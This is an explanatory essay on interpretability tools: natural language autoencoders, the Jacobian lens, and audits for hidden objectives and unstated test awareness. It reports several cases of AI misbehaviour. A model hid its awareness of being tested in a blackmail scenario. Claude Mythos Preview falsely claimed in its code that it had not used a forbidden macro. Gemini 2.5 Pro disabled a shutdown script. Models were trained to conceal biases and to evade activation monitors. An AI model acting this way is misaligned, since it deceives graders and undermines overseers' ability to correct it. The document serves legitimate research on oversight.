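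The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens.

### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian at positions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

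They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. A verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

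According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs has to infer the original language from faint traces in the English. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would most directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

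It is less clear that anyone needed the autoencoder to find them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined this case and three others from the original paper. In each, a Claude Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the later study's researchers had also worked on the autoencoders. A guess still needs checking, and the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to check this one, but the case is only weak evidence that the tool finds causes people would otherwise miss.

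### Unstated awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude uses the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

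Researchers can't check this reading directly because they can't observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion of being tested, and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A judge model counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

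| Manipulation | What the researchers did | Effect on measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts from real users and from programmers at Anthropic | Higher on many of the tests |
| Steering | Added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations | Rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations |
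| Realism edits | Rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests, such as a chemistry exam question as a message from someone in a laboratory | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it was in a test. Awareness stated in the model's own words exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports measured awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

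The figures were much lower in real use. The judge flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's programmers, both about designing evaluations, and under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they aren't calibrated. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule that one description out of 50 is enough makes the figures depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a share q of positions would produce a flagged description, the chance of flagging the transcript is

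1 − (1 − q)^50.

The chance is 5% if one position in a thousand would produce one, 39% if one in a hundred would, and 92% if one in twenty would. The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors, so a few false alarms could matter a good deal.

The measure also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 could easily skip the sentence stating that suspicion. But sampling can't fully explain the gap, because even the descriptions produced from tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test.

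Separate evidence indicates that Opus 4.6 recognises more tests than it mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to read activations rather than ask the model, because it may notice clues only when asked and may not answer honestly.

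Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But the readings would change in the same way if an activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark. The three manipulations therefore don't establish that the model *believes* it is in a test, and that claim rests on the verbaliser's choice of words.

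### False details, the choice of layer and garbled text

The verbaliser's descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was processing. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the text said the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly stated that someone was revealing a real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

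Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For each one, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a judge model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions evidently carry a lot of information, but a reader can't trust individual sentences. Anthropic advises reading them for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, which are more often true.

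More training may not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's runs, their rate stayed about the same while reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing both increased.

Part of the problem lies in what the reward can detect. Suppose that a description z is compatible with several activations, and let μ(z) be their average. Since all activations have length 1, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve is

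2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that narrows it down to east or west is informative. But it earns no extra reward, because east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. Lek and colleagues propose a version called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor uses the description to help clean up a noisy copy of the activation, so ruling out north and south helps. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while unsupported claims grew less.

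Each autoencoder also reads only one layer. The ones for the Claude models in the main tests read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, the text from an autoencoder at that depth never named the objective, while the text from one trained on a layer just before the middle did. A model may therefore represent something even if an evaluator doesn't find it at one layer.

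In some early runs, before the researchers introduced the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. The two models had begun to develop a private code, which the training allows because the reconstruction loss doesn't require readable English.

Fluent English could also contain a code, for instance in the choice between two synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording descriptions without changing their meaning, then measuring how well the reconstructor did with the new versions. If it had relied on hidden signals in the wording, its score should have fallen sharply. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training.

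This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but a code in the content would survive translation. If the verbaliser always invented a king for one kind of activation and a battle for another, a French version would still mention the king. Shortening the description to a few sentences did lower the score substantially, though, and so did removing contradictory claims. The researchers attribute this to lost information, which is reasonable. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the information the reconstructor used probably came from false ones.

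### The Jacobian lens

Another approach does without a translator altogether. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when one nudges each input. Here the input is the activation at layer ℓ and the output is the activation at the end of the network. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formula as

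J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ).

The average covers many prompts and all pairs of positions t and t′ where t′ is at or after t. The matrix J_ℓ maps an activation in the middle of the network to one at the end in a single step. The function "norm" rescales the result as the model's last layer would, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token.

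In Neuronpedia's online demonstration *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model writes out no reasoning, but the lens shows the intermediate step, "spider". This resembles the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, but once someone has fitted the lens's matrices, it doesn't require a separate study of each prompt.

The R-lens refines this method by using layerwise relevance propagation to compute the Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which adopts this change. Some positions in the text give very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average, so the J++ lens also sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In their early tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps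 more reliably than either older lens. Lenses of this kind list only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limitation by scoring whole phrases against an activation.

The lens is a matrix and contains no knowledge of the world, so it can't fill gaps by inventing a singer's name, as a verbaliser can. But its output is a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they relate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be "useful (but limited)" for suggesting explanations of unusual behaviour.

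Neither the lens nor the older tools did well in the most direct test so far of detecting unstated evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave any mention of evaluations out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt, which nobody has for an ordinary model. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles, all built on the original model without knowledge of the sign, but none predicted it reliably.

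The § label mainly shows that the model noticed an exam question. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the label, it wrote § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Whether a model has noticed an exam question ought to be one of the easier things to detect, which makes the failure more worrying. The study didn't test natural language autoencoders, and running one on this model would be an obvious next step.

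### Whether the translator is only guessing

The main objection to verbalisers and oracles is that their descriptions may reflect what a well-informed reader would guess instead of what the target model represents, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described a general version of this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system has represented the theft, but the camera shows nothing wrong. Suppose developers train a reporter to answer questions about what the system has represented, and grade it on cases that people can check. A reporter that translates those representations into answers would pass, but so would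 one that gives the answers a person would infer from the camera. The two differ only in cases like the theft, where nobody can grade them.

A natural language autoencoder partly avoids this, because nobody grades its descriptions for accuracy and training doesn't reward it for matching what people expect. But its warm start consists of another model's guesses, and rewarding reconstruction doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor may need only the claim about the words to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news describes what the activation does, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it is true. If two descriptions z_1 and z_2 lead to the same reconstruction,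 so that AR(z_1) = AR(z_2), they get the same reward even if one is true and the other false.

Zhang and Turner's experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support this argument. They trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model, with a warm start on descriptions in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with a normal warm start, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Both kinds of autoencoder usually got the last word of the input text right, which may account for most of their score. A version whose warm start described only the end of the text reached 0.67.

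Training removed material that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. So the verbaliser doesn't just repeat what the warm start taught it. However, false claims that help the reconstructor can remain.

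Verbalisers may convey nothing that a reader couldn't get from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model given only the text scored 64% on average, the same as the better of the two methods scored from activations. The researchers then trained the verbaliser, but not the target model, on facts about invented people. A faithful translation of the target's activations would have scored zero on questions about these people. The scores instead ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the type of question, because the verbaliser was using facts from its own training.

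The best evidence on the other side comes from models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers made for the original models, before they were trained on the secrets, and the verbalisers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could have guessed it from the hints. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues had verbalisers describe the difference between the secret-keeping model's activations and the original's, which recovered the word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, when the model hadn't yet written a hint. The text contained nothing to guess from at that point, so the information must have come from the activations.

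Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because the secret word stands out in unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues tested ordinary behaviour instead. In one of their cases, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a small program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They gave another model the transcript and asked it to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The researchers didn't let these tools alter the model's activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits Šekrst and Geld's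 distinction between finding an activation and explaining what it does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser could infer things an activation doesn't contain, and they treat its descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means. They also give reasons to expect the descriptions to be somewhat faithful. The verbaliser sees one activation rather than the whole conversation, so it has less to guess from, and nobody asks it leading questions. Because its reward depends on capturing the activation, it may also report something that the target model would hide. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

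Their strongest answer is an experiment that changes the model. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ between the two results to the model's activation:

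h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. The model began to give odd numbers more often, and more so than when they added a random direction. The set-up is fragile, and it didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. It is still better evidence than a reconstruction score, because a description with no connection to the model's choice would have been unlikely to produce this result.

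Šekrst and Geld recommend using this kind of test to check claims about what an activation does before anyone relies on them in an audit. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If the edit does change the reconstruction, researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Even a successful test of a claim about evaluation awareness wouldn't show whether the model believed it was being tested or had only noticed that the prompt looked artificial. Researchers could try to separate the two with real requests that look like exam questions and tests that look like ordinary work.

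## What interpretability would have to cover

Each tool for reading activations can recover something that a transcript leaves out, but a developer who relies on one needs to know what it would miss. The four ways a behaviour can be hidden lead to five requirements for a tool or combination of tools.

| Requirement | Why inspectors need it | How current tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery without a prior hypothesis | Nobody suspects an unsearched behaviour | Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens offer it, but probes don't |
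| Coverage of inputs people cannot read | A tool tested only on readable text might fail on unreadable text | Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly across ordinary languages |
| Validity without a known right answer | No text states what the model represented but did not write | Experiments that change activations can check some readings |
| Stability when developers train against the tool | Training could hide a behaviour from the tool without removing it | The evidence is mostly discouraging |
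| A stated miss rate | No search is complete, and some behaviours are computationally out of reach | Estimates exist only for planted traits |

### A distinction nobody had looked for

Sparse autoencoders produced an early example of discovery without a hypothesis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained them on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one direction for Base64, the encoding that turns "Hello" into SGVsbG8=. A larger dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third turned out to respond to Base64 that decodes to ordinary text rather than to an image or other data.

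This distinction helps a model predict the next character. Base64 writes three bytes as four characters, and the first of the four holds the top six bits of the first byte. In plain English text the top bit of each byte is always zero, so that character has to be a capital letter or one of a to f, like the S and the b in SGVsbG8=. The researchers hadn't been looking for this direction, and they could interpret it only because they knew how to decode Base64. If a dictionary had a direction for a code nobody knew, people could see that the direction responded to something but would have trouble saying what.

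### One request in plain and encoded form

Researchers could test whether a tool covers unreadable input by using a harmless request that a model follows in both forms, such as Erziev's "say abracadabra" in plain English and in Byzantine musical symbols. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Run both versions and record the activations at every layer.
2. Find the layer where the two sets of activations converge.
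3. Swap activations between prompts to test whether the model uses what they have in common.
4. Apply a probe trained on plain text to the encoded version.

The encoded request has more tokens than the plain version, so their words don't line up. The two are easiest to compare at the last position before the reply, where the model needs the content of the request to begin its answer.

Similarity there isn't enough, because any two requests have something in common just before a reply. Let x be the plain request, y a different request and E the encoding. A better score for layer ℓ is

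S_ℓ = cos( h_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(E(x)) ) − cos( h_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(E(y)) ),

where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. Averaged over many requests, the score should be near zero in layers that mostly reflect what the text looks like, and positive in layers that reflect what it asks for. With a code the model can't read, it should stay near zero throughout. If it doesn't, the score is measuring something else, such as length.

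For the swap, researchers could run the plain request "say hocus-pocus" and replace its activation at one layer with the activation from the encoded "say abracadabra". If the reply begins with "ab", the rest of the network can use content from an encoded request. The earliest layer where this works is the most informative, because a swap near the end of the network only copies the answer.

The probe could distinguish requests to say a word from requests to translate one. If it also works on the encoded version, a monitor trained on readable text may cover this code too. If the swap works but the probe doesn't respond, the model represents the request in a way the probe can't detect. A developer relying on that probe would miss such requests in encoded text, which people are least able to check for themselves.

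Several studies have done parts of this. In Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used the same internal representations of smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and changing them changed its answers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues found in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) that when Llama 2 models translated from French to Chinese, their middle layers often favoured the English word. In the 2025 study of a model trained to reason in ROT13, researchers recovered much of the plain text from the model's activations, most successfully in the middle-to-late layers. They used the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens.

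These models are all old, and the results may not extend to codes that a model learned by accident, because French and Chinese are common in training data and the ROT13 model had special training. No published study appears to have carried out all four steps on encodings like Erziev's.

### Checking a reading when nobody knows the answer

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because of a statistical error, they found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

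One safeguard is to run every tool on a randomised network too and discount whatever it finds there. This catches a tool that reports structure where there is none, but not one that misdescribes real structure. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

Researchers can also check one tool with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and then referred back to that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, the model's earlier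 answer also contributed more than the calculator's. The agreement makes this account more credible, because the graph can't contain a made-up explanation, as a verbaliser's description can. But the researchers still had to interpret the graph, and by then they knew what they expected to find.

### The hidden-objective audits

Researchers can also get a known answer by planting one in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a Claude model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only chat with the model, without access to its parameters or training data.

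The objective was to do what the model believed reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, would score highly. The model first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor had to discover that this one objective explained the model's odd habits.

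AI agents later repeated the audit. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

The 2026 rerun removed this advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original audit.

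| Training data the agent could search | Without either autoencoder | With the natural language autoencoder | With the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Did not reliably find the motive | Could find it | No reliable improvement |
| Pre-training data, including the invented documents | Did well, often finding the documents almost at once | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Did worse than with pre-training data alone | Found it more often | No reliable improvement |

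The sparse autoencoder had directions for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. That idea appeared rarely or never in its training text, so it had little chance to learn a direction for it. The verbaliser already had the concept because it began as a copy of the audited model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbaliser described this as a known reward-model bias.

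The agents did worse with more training data because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Such assumptions about where to look limit the usefulness of tools for discovery.

The natural language autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it did not help them find many more habits. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with those of the earlier audits.

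### From planted traits to natural ones

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any were right.

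With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Good evidence didn't always lead to success. Agents underused some tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn what they saw into a hypothesis.

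Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

This is a reason to be cautious about the hidden-objective audits, because the audited model also learned from documents. Those documents gave its motive a name that a verbaliser could repeat, whereas a motive that arose during reinforcement learning might have no name. But developers also trained these models to conceal their traits, and many natural flaws are not concealed. Planted traits could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

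Interpretability has had a few successes with behaviour that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. The verbaliser's descriptions treated the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote that this was its aim. Such cases show that the tool can help, but not how often it fails, because nobody knows how many similar cases it missed.

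Even with planted traits, a perfect score can leave a lot of uncertainty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) began with 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their trait on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen model did. The new method worked on all seven. By the same calculation as for clean tests, this is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 35%, since 0.65^7 ≈ 0.05. The result also does not cover the six models that showed their traits less clearly, which may be a better guide to natural flaws.

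For natural flaws, auditors could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that one tool finds n_1 flaws, a second finds n_2, and m of these are the same. If the tools work independently, the total number is about

N ≈ n_1 n_2 / m.

If two tools find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. But tools that read the same activations are likely to miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

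*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach that the Alignment Research Center is working on. The plan is to monitor training, record the structure that a model acquires and use it to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Like the methods for estimating rare outputs from activations, this wouldn't require an example of the failure. It would give developers something close to a stated miss rate, but the necessary estimators don't yet exist for large language models.

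### Training against the tool

The last step of the plan that Winer describes is to train the model until the estimated risk falls. The estimate is meant to be used this way, but training against it could also make it less reliable. If the estimator misses certain failures, training could replace the failures it detects with ones it doesn't.

Something similar happened to written reasoning in Google's small training run, and it can happen to activations too. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that several kinds of activation monitor can fail when someone optimises against them.

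Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one tool out of training and using it only for checks. This works less well if they keep retraining until the model passes, because they are then selecting for models that pass the check. To test stability convincingly, researchers would train models with planted traits against one tool, then measure whether the training removed the trait or only stopped the tool from detecting it.

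### Training the inspector

Researchers can teach people a model's unfamiliar concepts instead of translating them into familiar terms. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. For each concept, they searched for the simplest direction v that did so:

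minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn.

Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated each concept, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again. In one position, most players would capture with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them. On one concept, one of them improved from zero to two correct out of four positions. With numbers this small, it is hard to tell learning from practice or luck, but the players' comments also suggested that they understood the plans.

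The study is the best evidence that an ability can be hidden from experts because they lack training, and that suitable examples can supply some of that training. Doing the same for a language model would be hard. A strong chess program can confirm that a move is good, but nobody can easily confirm that an inspector has understood a model's concept of, say, a trustworthy user. Few fields have inspectors as skilled as grandmasters, and a language model may have far more concepts than anyone could study before a newer model replaces it. Filtering for teachable concepts makes sense when the aim is to improve human chess, but a safety auditor would also need to know about the concepts that nobody could learn.

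### Complete explanations or targeted tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of how a network works or for tools that solve particular problems. The two best-known industry teams have moved towards tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

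Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests but was much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than simple steering, despite years of work on them.

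In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Nanda and colleagues investigated this without needing to examine the model's internals. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

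The team also regrets spending much of 2024 on making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because it learned little about whether they were useful. It had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers the autoencoders good for finding things nobody expected.

Anthropic's team followed a year later, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes its shift from trying to fully explain networks to research that should help safety work within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Another is that real incidents of unwanted behaviour need investigation. In its monitoring, the team already uses tools that turn activations into text, but it doesn't consider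 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Critics think this gives up too much. In a comment on the DeepMind statement, Richard Ngo wrote that such reasoning "steers people away from making important scientific contributions", and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work judged by a measurable result will gradually stop producing understanding. It objects especially to natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. It advises researchers to either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want some people to continue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

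The evidence favours targeted tools for problems that someone has already noticed. These tools are weaker where the requirements are hardest to meet, because a proxy task needs an answer that someone can check. A blind audit comes closest to testing whether auditors can discover an unknown problem, but it still relies on someone having planted the problem for them to find.

How complete an account needs to be depends on its use. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, described the hope of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other methods. If those figures applied evenly, a monitor would have an 81% chance of catching a given concept on a given occasion. That could be very useful against a scheme with many steps, since each step gives the monitor another chance. It would not support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because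 the ability might depend on concepts the monitor misses.

A complete account may also be more feasible than the two teams assume. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In this view, most apparent mixtures come from a neuron extending its role step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons' roles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (It counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.)

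The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and others have found it controversial, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* indicates. In a model with more than a million neurons, 2% would still be tens of thousands. Someone could also know what every neuron responds to and still not know what the neurons do together.

### Models built to be easier to inspect

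Developers could also change the models instead of the tools. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a language model from units that work like statements in logic. Each unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present):

A and B: A · B
A and not B: A · (1 − B).

A detector is easiest to read when its value is close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v, which is largest at one half. Pushed too hard, the penalty ruined the model. If v has average μ and variance Var(v), the average penalty is

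E[ v(1 − v) ] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(v).

A detector stuck at 0 gets no penalty, so training produced detectors that were perfectly clear but carried no information. This is a small, exact example of optimizing a measure of legibility in a way that defeats its purpose. Oskin fixed the problem by also requiring each detector to vary with the input.

The finished model predicted text about as well as a conventional one, and 78% of the detectors in one type of layer and 50% in the other were clear and responded to context. But only about half of the detectors in the first type of layer had outputs that matched a category of words. Abstract concepts were still spread over many units, so the design made simple features easier to read, but not the concepts an auditor would care about most.

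Removing the tokenizer is a more limited change. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reads bytes directly and groups them according to how hard the next byte is to predict. At up to 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as a comparable model with a tokenizer. It has no fixed list of word pieces, so it can't have glitch tokens in the usual sense.

A model that takes raw bytes as input might still read Byzantine musical symbols, because no tokenizer would split or merge the bytes that carry the hidden letters. Removing the tokenizer could therefore make such codes easier for the model to read, though people still could not read them.
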